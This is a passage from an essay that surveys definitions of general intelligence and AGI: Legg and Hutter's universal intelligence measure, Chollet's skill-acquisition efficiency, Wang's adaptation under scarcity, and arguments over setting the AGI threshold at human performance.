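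The researchers could also edit the representations. When they moved "clever" from one role to another, a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. These edits had the intended effect about 90% of the time in the model they studied most closely. They conclude that neural networks approach symbol systems without exactly becoming them, a position called limitivism.

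All this evidence comes from tasks with obvious structure, such as arithmetic, logic and short sentences, and McCoy and colleagues had to guess the roles in advance. They also acknowledge earlier findings that networks often handle new combinations badly. For example, a network trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when the word appeared as the object. Nothing yet found inside a language model meets Newell and Simon's definition, which requires stable expressions and symbols that can stand for anything. A model and its harness together may fit the definition better, because when the model writes a program and the harness runs it, the system is interpreting expressions in almost exactly Newell and Simon's sense.

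Rosenbloom's solution is to loosen the definition of a symbol. He counts as a symbol any element that has no smaller symbols as parts and is distinct from the others, and he lets symbols carry numbers. Each unit of a neural network then qualifies, so the success of neural networks supports his Hybrid Symbol Systems Hypothesis. But under this definition, it is hard to name a computing device that would not count as a symbol system.

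Newell and Simon claimed that general intelligent action requires a physical symbol system. Under their own strict definition of such a system, this claim now looks doubtful. But a language model would refute it only if the model were generally intelligent, and people still disagree about that.

### The abilities that people usually list

Many writers describe general intelligence by listing abilities, regardless of the mechanism that produces them. The lists vary, but they usually include reasoning under uncertainty, knowledge (including common sense), planning, learning, and communication in ordinary language. Most also require the system to combine these abilities when needed to reach a goal.

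Suppose an office assistant learns on Monday that Thursday's meeting must move to another city, because the client's director has broken her leg and cannot travel. The assistant has to:

- understand an email asking for "somewhere quiet near her office";
- know, without being told, that the director will need a room she can reach without stairs;
- judge how likely it is that a threatened rail strike will go ahead;
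- order the bookings so that no cancellation deadline passes too early;
- learn the company's new travel system, which rejects the first request for lack of a cost code.

These would have to be handled together, because the strike affects which hotel to book, the broken leg affects which hotels are suitable, and the message to the other guests depends on both.

Bakshi, who writes as a lawyer, lists twenty-three requirements that any general intelligence would need, leaving out traits that humans merely happen to have. This is the right way to choose requirements, but it is hard to apply when humans are the only example. Bakshi also argues that no single advance in architecture can produce AGI, because progress on one kind of requirement does not carry over to the others. Language models are evidence against this, since one training method improved their grammar, coding and reasoning together.

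It can also be hard to tell whether a system has an ability at all. Bakshi cites research in which GPT-4 matched or beat people on most tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. Other researchers reworded such tests and found that language models did much worse.

### Whether it takes a body

Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen requires hands, unlike the office example. So does the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's house. The usual definition of AGI counts only cognitive tasks, and METR's stricter one also leaves out physical work, so researchers can assess software without building a robot. Both definitions are narrower than Newell and Simon's bar, because many real situations require moving things, and Newell and Simon listed hand-eye coordination among the abilities that symbol systems were acquiring.

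In 2026 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that cognitive and physical intelligence separate so cleanly. People learn to judge whether a sofa will fit up a staircase, or whether a pile of plates is about to fall, through years of handling things. Some researchers think bodily experience also shapes abstract thought. Bakshi cites the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argue that people use metaphor to build abstract concepts from that experience, as when we say that prices rise. AI researchers have long known that leaving the body out is an assumption. In *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, written around 1990, Kirsh listed among the field's big issues whether one can study cognition as a disembodied process without solving the grounding problem.

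In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues reply with the example of Stephen Hawking. According to a summary by Johnson, a writer at their university, Hawking interacted almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Chen and his colleagues conclude that motor abilities are not a prerequisite for general intelligence. They also point out that nobody considers humans less intelligent for being unable to control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

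Hawking is a good example against the view that intelligence requires moving or lifting things, but a much weaker one against Mitchell. He could see and hear, and he had walked, climbed and handled objects for some twenty years before he fell ill, so his case can't show that a mind could have acquired his abilities without those senses and experiences. People who have never had the use of their limbs would be better evidence, although they too perceive the world and grow up among other people.

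Whether AGI must include physical skill depends on which tasks people choose to count, so experiments can't settle it. But they can test whether a system needs a body to acquire the cognitive skills. If systems that learned only from text, images and video came to judge staircases and piles of plates as reliably as people do, there would be much less reason for Mitchell's doubt, even though those systems still couldn't carry the sofa.

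## Intelligence as success across environments and as efficient learning

Newell and Simon set the scope of general intelligent action by comparison with people. Other researchers have tried to define intelligence without that comparison, so that one definition could cover people, dogs, flies and machines that resemble none of them.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter, a machine learning theorist, looked for what ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists had in common. All ten describe an individual that deals with surroundings it doesn't fully know and succeeds to some degree at what it is trying to do. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of the sentence mathematically.

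### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Mathematically, the agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment is a similar rule for observations and rewards. These definitions don't depend on how the agent or environment works inside, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing keys.

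Legg and Hutter's example is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count of the results will notice and change the guess.

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that did not assume language, so they conveyed the goal through rewards, as people do when training a dog. The agent has to work out the rules from the rewards. Every agent has the goal of collecting reward, and the environment determines whether that means winning at chess or finding the way out of a maze.

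Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to add up rewards over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the explorer is far behind, with 36 points to about 90. After 1,000 steps it is ahead, with 936 to about 900. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards get, and they did not want to choose that weight. They therefore allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment has its own balance of early and late reward. An agent's score in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect there.

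### The formula

Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Intelligence tests already rely on the principle of preferring the simplest pattern that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 but continues with 58, which the examiner will mark wrong.

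To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it. A trillion random coin flips almost certainly have a high K, since no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce them. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which gives the formula

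Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all the environments. Legg and Hutter call Υ (upsilon) the agent's universal intelligence.

K measures how complicated an environment is, not how hard it is to do well there. An extremely complicated environment could still give the full reward whatever the agent did.

Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure. It plays chess very well, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue fails in almost every other environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions earned a reward after which observations scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

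AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described some years earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and gives simpler environments more weight. After each observation it updates the weights, considers all the possible futures, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI comes top because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the theory behind it. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would need K, which no computer can calculate, and an impossible amount of computation.

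### A specialist against a generalist

A small example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. Suppose there are only three environments: a game that gives a reward whenever the player presses a different button from last time, a maze, and a card game. One agent, the specialist, only alternates buttons, while another, the generalist, does fairly well in all three environments.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
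|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button game | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Card game | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist's universal intelligence is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. The generalist's is slightly lower, at 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.244.

That is an odd result for a measure of general intelligence. It happens because the specialist's one skill is in the simplest environment, which has more weight than the other two together. With infinitely many environments the effect is weaker, but the simplest ones still contribute by far the most to the total, so the measure mainly rewards breadth across simple environments.

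### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a program that describes chess could be one word long. Theorists therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and measure K on that machine.

The choice of machine usually matters little. Any such machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most that length. For a string of a billion bits, an extra thousand bits is negligible. But the intelligence formula has K in an exponent, so an extra thousand bits would divide an environment's weight by 2 to the power of 1,000.

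A one-bit change in K can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on another reference machine the maze has a K of 2 and the button game a K of 3. The specialist's total falls to 0.125. The generalist does equally well in both environments, so its total stays at 0.244, now almost twice the specialist's, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided that the reference machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. For any computable rule of behaviour, the paper constructs a reference machine that favours that rule. On that machine, the environment with the most weight behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it.

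An AIXI that used this machine would follow the rule unless it expected almost no reward from doing so. It would never discover that the punishment was imaginary, because it could find out only by breaking the rule. If the rule correctly predicted only every third item in a sequence of 0s and 1s, this AIXI would keep being right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time.

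This kind of AIXI agent can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the ordinary reference machine, while an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum on a machine chosen to favor it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter call the rigged machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would exclude them. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can simulate each other, but his equations had no solution. Another option is to require short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard, and short translators wouldn't guarantee much. Leike and Hutter estimate that a machine rigged to hold AIXI to a rule until its expected reward drops below 1% of the maximum needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

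I don't think this makes the measure useless. Researchers could agree on a simple machine in advance, and Deep Blue would probably score low on any machine not designed to favour chess. But the order of agents with similar scores would depend on which machine the researchers chose, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on anyone's choices.

Others object to the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for this formula. Although the razor is a sensible way to choose between explanations, it takes a further argument to show that an agent's success in simple environments should count for more than its success in complicated ones.

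### A definition that nobody can calculate

No program can compute K for every string. To be sure it had found the shortest program for a string, it would have to rule out every shorter one, including those that are still running and might yet print the string. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, so a calculation can get closer and closer to the true value without ever reaching it. The paper adds that this makes the measure hard to turn into a practical test.

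Legg and Hutter defended their definition by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity of any kind, even though nobody can check for every possible regularity. They keep this definition and improve their tests, because if randomness meant passing the existing tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. For intelligence, Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent on a large random sample of environments, with a substitute for K that also accounts for how long a program runs.

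This is a fair defence of a definition that one can't apply exactly, but a weaker defence of the particular number, because sampling environments also requires a reference machine.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that task scores measure skill, and that skill is merely the product of intelligence.

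People easily confuse skill with intelligence because the two go together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A chess program's skill may have come from its engineers instead, so it is not evidence of that ability. Chollet says a program whose engineers supplied its skill is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

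Engineers can also produce skill by adding training data. A program could store a good move for each of many millions of situations in a video game and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. Given enough data it would play well, but the stored moves would not help with a different game. Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, which practised the game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

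Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of three things. Priors are what the system knows before it begins, whether from evolution or from an engineer. Experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from those that the system and its developers have met before.

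His formal version separates the learner from what it learns. The learner practises a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen record of what it can now do, which then faces new situations without further help. If the learner is a method for training neural networks on games, the skill program is the trained network that plays one game. The network's results show how much skill the method produced, but intelligence is a property of the method.

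Suppose two systems with the same priors learn an unfamiliar card game. One wins 60% of its hands after 20 hands of practice, and the other needs 20,000 hands to reach the same rate. They are now equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the quick learner is much more intelligent. It would rate as less intelligent if its designers had built in a strategy for similar games. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) expresses this roughly as the speed of learning divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure.

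The idea has a history in psychology. Legg and Hutter quote Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and ask whether a young child, who learns faster, is as intelligent as an adult, who makes fewer mistakes. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) favors the child, noting that people are more likely to call someone gifted for learning fast than for knowing a lot.

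Chollet argues that human learning is efficient even though evolution trained humans for hundreds of millions of years. Natural selection, he says, passes on very little information, and only about features of the world that stay the same for long periods. People are therefore born with little knowledge, most of it shared with other animals.

Language models are harder to rate by Chollet's definition. One can treat the learner as the training method, which needed an enormous amount of text, or as the finished model, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt and has the text among its priors. Either way, the text belongs in the denominator, so a model can do very well on tests of knowledge and still rate poorly. The rating also depends heavily on how one counts the text, and there is no agreed way to measure how much of it bears on a given new task.

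Some evidence suggests that the distinction between skill and intelligence matters for these models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models' results on twelve benchmarks. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, as people do on intelligence tests. Ilić and Gignac nevertheless proposed calling this "achievement" instead of intelligence, because it looked like accumulated knowledge and they found little sign of the ability to solve new problems. The models they studied predate those that reason at length before answering, so the finding may not hold for current systems.

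Chollet sensibly aims for a useful definition of intelligence and doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in the form of a dialogue, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence and expresses doubt that the everyday notion reduces to it. For example, an experienced judge might become slow to learn anything new but still reason expertly about difficult cases. By Chollet's definition her intelligence would have dropped sharply, but many people would say that she had lost only part of it.

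### Intelligence under scarcity

According to *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (2014), the AI researcher Pei Wang in 1995 defined an information-processing system as intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings despite having "insufficient knowledge and resources".

Insufficient knowledge and resources means that the system is finite, open and works in real time. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that a finite system has too little space to store everything and too little time to process it. An open system must handle tasks whose content nobody specified before it was built. Working in real time means that problems can arrive at any moment and leave no time to find a perfect answer. In Wang's sense, a system adapts when it uses past experience to predict what will happen and divides its limited resources among unlimited demands.

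A doctor in a busy emergency department works under all of these conditions. She doesn't know which patients will come in next, can't run every test, and has to decide who gets her attention first. For Wang, intelligence consists of coping with such conditions.

AIXI has to learn which environment it is in, but it has unlimited computing power and never has to choose what to compute. The most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's definition therefore doesn't count as intelligent by Wang's, which requires adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources.

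Legg and Hutter reject such conditions, including Newell and Simon's clause about limits of speed and complexity. They argue that if every real system has limited resources, the definition need not say so. If a new kind of computing removed the limits, they say, it would be absurd to deny that the resulting enormously powerful machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

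The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by resources, but Wang only requires that resources be scarce and doesn't count a system as more intelligent for using fewer of them. The argument about machines with unlimited resources is stronger, because most people would call AIXI intelligent if it somehow existed, and Wang has to say that it solves problems by some means other than intelligence.

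Definitions of intelligence disagree about the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table prepared in advance. Legg and Hutter accept that it would be intelligent if it did well across a wide range of environments, and say they don't care how it does it. They say the same about Searle's Chinese room. Wang would exclude the table because its makers had to foresee every question. Chollet would give it almost no credit because it consists entirely of priors. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which also includes limited energy, time and memory in its definition, excludes a large random table because storing many states is not enough; what a system retains has to help it predict, choose or recover.

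Wang's definition is more useful for describing what kind of thing intelligence is than for comparing two systems. It provides no numerical measure, and *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* identifies measurement as where the difficulty starts.

### No free lunch

All these definitions assume that a system can be good at solving problems in general, or at least a very wide range of them. The no-free-lunch theorems, by David Wolpert and William Macready, seem to rule this out. They imply that any two search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

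Suppose, for example, that a light can flash either red or green. It has flashed red three times, and someone has to guess the next colour. The full sequence will be either four reds or three reds and a green. If both are equally likely, guessing red is no better than guessing green. When all sequences are equally likely, expecting patterns to continue therefore gives no advantage on average.

Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. It gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, and a world where the pattern continues usually has a shorter description. Chollet makes a similar point about the real universe, whose physical laws make some problems far more common than others.

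The reply is correct, and it refutes the claim that mathematics forbids general intelligence. But it works only because some environments count for more than others, so it depends on choosing the weights well. Leike and Hutter found the same difficulty with the reference machine. No method does well at everything, and a method that does well over a wide range must have assumptions that suit that range.

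Chollet takes this as a reason to stop pursuing universal intelligence. Human intelligence is broad, he argues, but it isn't universal. People are very good at finding a short route through a few dozen points on a map. When experimenters asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. People can solve puzzles about fitting shapes together in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and are almost unable to solve them in four. Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains with the same body, but could not survive on the surface of Venus.

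He therefore ties his measure to tasks within human experience, although his definition would allow any scope. One practical reason is that efficiency has to be measured on some set of tasks, and human tasks are the only wide range that researchers currently know how to assess. Another is that people are bad at recognising intelligence that doesn't resemble their own. For example, hardly anyone thinks of octopus camouflage as clever, although it is complex and highly adaptable.

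The other reason is that a fair comparison has to control for what each side knows at the start, and psychologists have a reasonable account of what humans know at the start. It includes basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and space. Chollet built a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that is supposed to require no knowledge beyond these.

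Chollet's definition begins with learning but uses people as its frame of reference. He acknowledges that intelligence very different from ours could exist and have value. That frame of reference may make the result narrower than the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

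### A scale with no mark for AGI

Legg and Hutter's measure gives every agent a number between 0 and 1. A random agent is near the bottom of the ordinary range, a simple learner is higher, and AIXI is at the top. The formula doesn't set a score at which an agent becomes an AGI. The human score could serve as the threshold, but nobody knows what it is. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments. They weren't sure about more complicated ones, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might already do about as well as people there.

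Chollet describes general intelligence as a spectrum, not something a system either has or lacks. A system's place on it depends on how wide its scope is and how efficiently it learns within that scope. Anyone who wants to build a general system must therefore choose a scope and then a threshold. He proposes human tasks as the scope and the human ability to generalise as the threshold, but these are his choices and don't follow from the definition.

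Wang's definition separates systems that adapt with limited knowledge and resources from those that don't, but that distinction doesn't help define AGI. Dogs and people both adapt this way, and the definition sets no level of performance that a machine must reach.

These definitions can support a claim that one machine is more general than another, or learns faster. Calling a machine AGI also requires a cut-off, which the definitions don't provide and most people take from human performance.

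## Why the threshold is set at human performance

Companies that build AI also set the threshold for AGI by human performance. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three companies' definitions. Microsoft says that AGI often means the point at which an AI matches human performance at all tasks. Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definitions differ in how many tasks the AI must perform and how well.

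The usual reasons for setting the threshold at human performance are that people are the only known case of general intelligence, that a machine at their level could take over any job, and that tests with human scores already exist. These reasons don't all support the same threshold.

### The only known example

People have general intelligence to a greater degree than anything else we know of. A standard for general intelligence should come from something that has it, so it should come from people. Several prominent definitions of AGI, including Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, rely on this argument.

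The human example also shows that the goal is reachable, which has not been shown for AIXI. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that the brain is a machine, that engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave roughly as a person does. Psychologists have also studied how people develop adult abilities. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, adopted human level as a pragmatic goal and used developmental psychology to map the abilities that lead to it.

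Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, denies that people have general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, states, "Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way". Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive in the physical world, such as walking and recognising objects. Their intelligence seems general to them because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

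The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. Programs that play far better than he does are not particularly hard to write, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. They add that some animals navigate by echolocation, which people do poorly or not at all.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this. They reply that even if it is true, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

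Hassabis's sense of "general" is too broad to separate people from machines that nobody would call intelligent, because even an old home computer could learn anything computable if it had a suitable program and unlimited memory and time. LeCun's standard is too strict for anything to meet, because every finite system handles only a tiny sliver of the possible problems. The word is useful only as a comparison. For example, a person who can learn medicine, plumbing or chess is more general than an engine that only plays chess. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can do or quickly learn a wide range of things, which is all the argument from example needs. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people are not very good at chess, but they don't show that people's abilities are narrow.

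Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that "human-level intelligence" is "a sociological comparison" and can't serve as a theoretical definition. People differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, so "the level of a human" has no fixed meaning. Even if researchers agreed on a representative person, that person would be good at the tasks of a particular environment and culture but would fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine.

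Majumdar would replace the phrase with a statement that specifies which tasks count, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. Without these, he says, a claim that something is AGI is undefined, which is worse than being false. He also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop qualifying as AGI. Suppose the definition requires success on 95% of tasks and a system achieves exactly that. If one task in every thousand changes from a kind it can do to a kind it can't, its success rate falls to 94.9% and it no longer qualifies.

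Every pass mark is sensitive to small changes, so this sensitivity is a weaker objection to the human threshold than it may seem. A learner driver can fail by one point, but driving tests are still meaningful. Majumdar is right that most one-sentence definitions leave the terms of the comparison unspecified. But a careful author can specify them and still use people as the comparison, as Burnell and colleagues partly do with their ten faculties and representative sample of adults. The resulting comparison is sociological, and it fails only if someone presents it as a natural boundary in the mathematics of intelligence.

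### Taking over human work, including AI research

Gubrud wanted to know when machines could replace people in industry and war. If a machine can do whatever people can do, it can do any of their jobs, including designing AI systems. Many writers on the risks of AI care most about that job.

I. J. Good opened his 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed everyone at all intellectual activities would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

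Chalmers argues in steps from "AI", a system at least as intelligent as an average human, to "AI+", one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and then to "AI++", one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

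Chalmers attaches a condition to each step: nothing must prevent it, such as a war or a decision to stop.

Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++. People built the AI+, and it is better than people at building machines, so it can build something better than itself. This reasoning does not apply to a machine that only equals an average adult, because an average adult can't design an AI system. Chalmers instead bases the step from AI to AI+ on the general tendency of computer technology to improve. So if the threshold matters because of the intelligence explosion, it should be set at the level of the best AI researchers at AI research, which is much higher than the average adult's level and also much narrower.

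A related argument does make parity the trigger. Chalmers credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version by Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of designers' work, and that machines equal to the human designers take over. After two years their speed doubles, so they do the next two years' work in one. The doublings then take

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

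in total, and the speed would become infinite by the end of the fourth year. Chalmers points out that physics forbids this, but he thinks machines might still get far beyond human speed before they hit a limit. The weak point is the assumption that thinking is the only thing that takes time. A designer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a factory to make the chip.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, named similar limits in her 2025 talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, saying that bugs, poor research judgment and physical constraints might slow AI's contribution to AI research. She also reported that Google had already used its Gemini model to speed up model training by 1%, which saved millions of dollars. The limits may have loosened since, but the Gemini case shows that AI started to speed up its own development well before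 any system matched people across the board.

A machine could replace AI researchers without matching people at everything. One that did their work perfectly but could not judge whether a pile of plates was about to fall would fail many definitions of AGI, yet it could still set off Good's intelligence explosion. A machine with the all-round ability of an average adult would not be much use in an AI laboratory, but it would change the labour market enormously, since its owner could run a million copies.

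Others doubt that any such threshold marks a sharp change. *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay from AI Snake Oil, argues that it wouldn't be obvious when someone had built AGI, because crossing a capability threshold brings no discontinuity in what AI systems are like or how they affect the world. A company's announcement of AGI would therefore give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. The argument is persuasive for announcements and for jobs that change slowly because employers adapt slowly, but less so for AI research, where the employer is the AI company and can put a new model to work the same day.

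### Tests with human scores

People have been taking exams and intelligence tests for over a century, so researchers can give a machine the same questions and compare its results with people's results. In a 2014 survey of the field, Goertzel thought that testing whether a machine had reached human level might be relatively straightforward. His examples were the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and a robot graduating from elementary school or university. He considered measures of partial progress much more controversial.

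The difference is justified because a robot that has earned a degree has done everything the degree requires, so nobody has to decide how much each part is worth, as they would for a robot that writes excellent essays but can't find the lecture hall.

Convenience is a reason to use a human bar only if a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. When a person passes a law exam, we assume she can also handle a confused client, because in people those abilities tend to go together. Fletcher and Khan doubt that this assumption holds for AI. Benchmarks mostly consist of well-specified tasks, whereas people often show their intelligence most clearly when goals conflict, information is missing and the rules are unclear. Fletcher and Khan point out that Google's search engine has beaten any single person's recall of facts for at least a decade, yet nobody has called it AGI. Testing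 human intelligence has had problems too, since early IQ tests favoured certain kinds of knowledge and people used the results for political ends. Fletcher and Khan conclude that human-level intelligence is neither a neutral target nor a single threshold.

Goldfeder and colleagues object to human baselines for a different reason, which is that scores capped at the level of the best human don't measure abilities beyond it. A program that improves by playing against itself can surpass people without imitating them, and some valuable tasks are ones that no human can do.

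They argue that a useful goal must be feasible, consistent with its name, and possible to assess, and that each of the popular definitions fails at least one of these tests. Legg and Hutter's is not feasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can, which they call inconsistent because it is called general but covers only human tasks. OpenAI's is impossible to assess because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing.

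One proposed replacement for AGI is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. It is measured by how fast it learns something new.

The proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues keeps a human threshold and raises it, since the system must be able to beat people at everything people do. It is also still hard to assess, because someone has to choose the tasks used to measure how fast a system learns, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Their case against human baselines is good advice for engineers who want to build the best possible protein-folding program, but it doesn't give a way to tell when a machine is general without referring to people.

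### An arbitrary point on a longer scale

People have reason to care about the human level because it is the level at which a machine could replace them. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", and as a claim about intelligence this is surely right, since nothing in Legg and Hutter's scale changes at the human score. The early AGI researchers expected machines to pass the human level because there is no reason to think that humans are the most intelligent thing possible.

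Agüera y Arcas goes further, arguing that AGI need not reach human level because a system can be general without being skilled. He says we got AGI "when we started to have language", meaning that the first large language models already qualified, though they were barely articulate. In a 2026 essay, Toner takes a similar view of the original ChatGPT of November 2022, which was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way that no earlier AI system had been.

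But generality and skill can't be entirely independent. A program that answers "yes" to every question attempts law, medicine and chemistry, but nobody would call it general. To count the tasks a system can do, we first need to decide how well it must do them. The early chatbots were very broad if a recognisable attempt was enough, and quite narrow if the standard was a competent professional. Agüera y Arcas has therefore chosen a low bar, with the drawback that a machine can pass it without being able to do anybody's job.

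### The uneven profile

So far the talk of a human "level" has assumed that abilities rise more or less together. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) complains that most AI research treats intelligence as a roughly linear measure. Its writer imagines a language model that matches people at almost any individual cognitive task, and can even string some together, yet is "as dumb as a brick" when put to work in an office. Chalmers acknowledged that his argument assumed a single measure of intelligence for comparing any two systems, and that someone might reject this assumption.

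Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes the AI of 2026 as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. He disagrees that it already has the raw intelligence and only needs the right scaffolding, or harness, because he thinks some of the gaps are in raw skill. He adds that if nobody has built the right scaffolding yet, nobody has built AGI yet either.

A system with uneven abilities is hard to describe as being "at" human level. Suppose a system has three abilities, and a score of 1 means that it matches the human comparison. The numbers below are invented, and real abilities have no common scale.

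| Ability | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Programming | 0.7 | 2 | 6 |
| Learning a new job | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

In year 1 the system is clearly below people overall, although it already recalls facts far better than anyone. In year 3 it beats them at two of the three abilities, which satisfies a definition that requires "most" but not one that requires "all". By year 5 its weakest ability has reached 1, and for the first time it can do everything people can do. By then it programs far better than they do, so the three scores never all equal 1 at the same time.

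If a system's best score is r times its worst, then its best score is r when its worst reaches 1, the human level. The system can match humans exactly on every task only if r is 1, and there is no reason to expect that from a machine that learns differently from people and has a more reliable memory. Gubrud had already suspected, for other reasons, that matching people would mean surpassing them.

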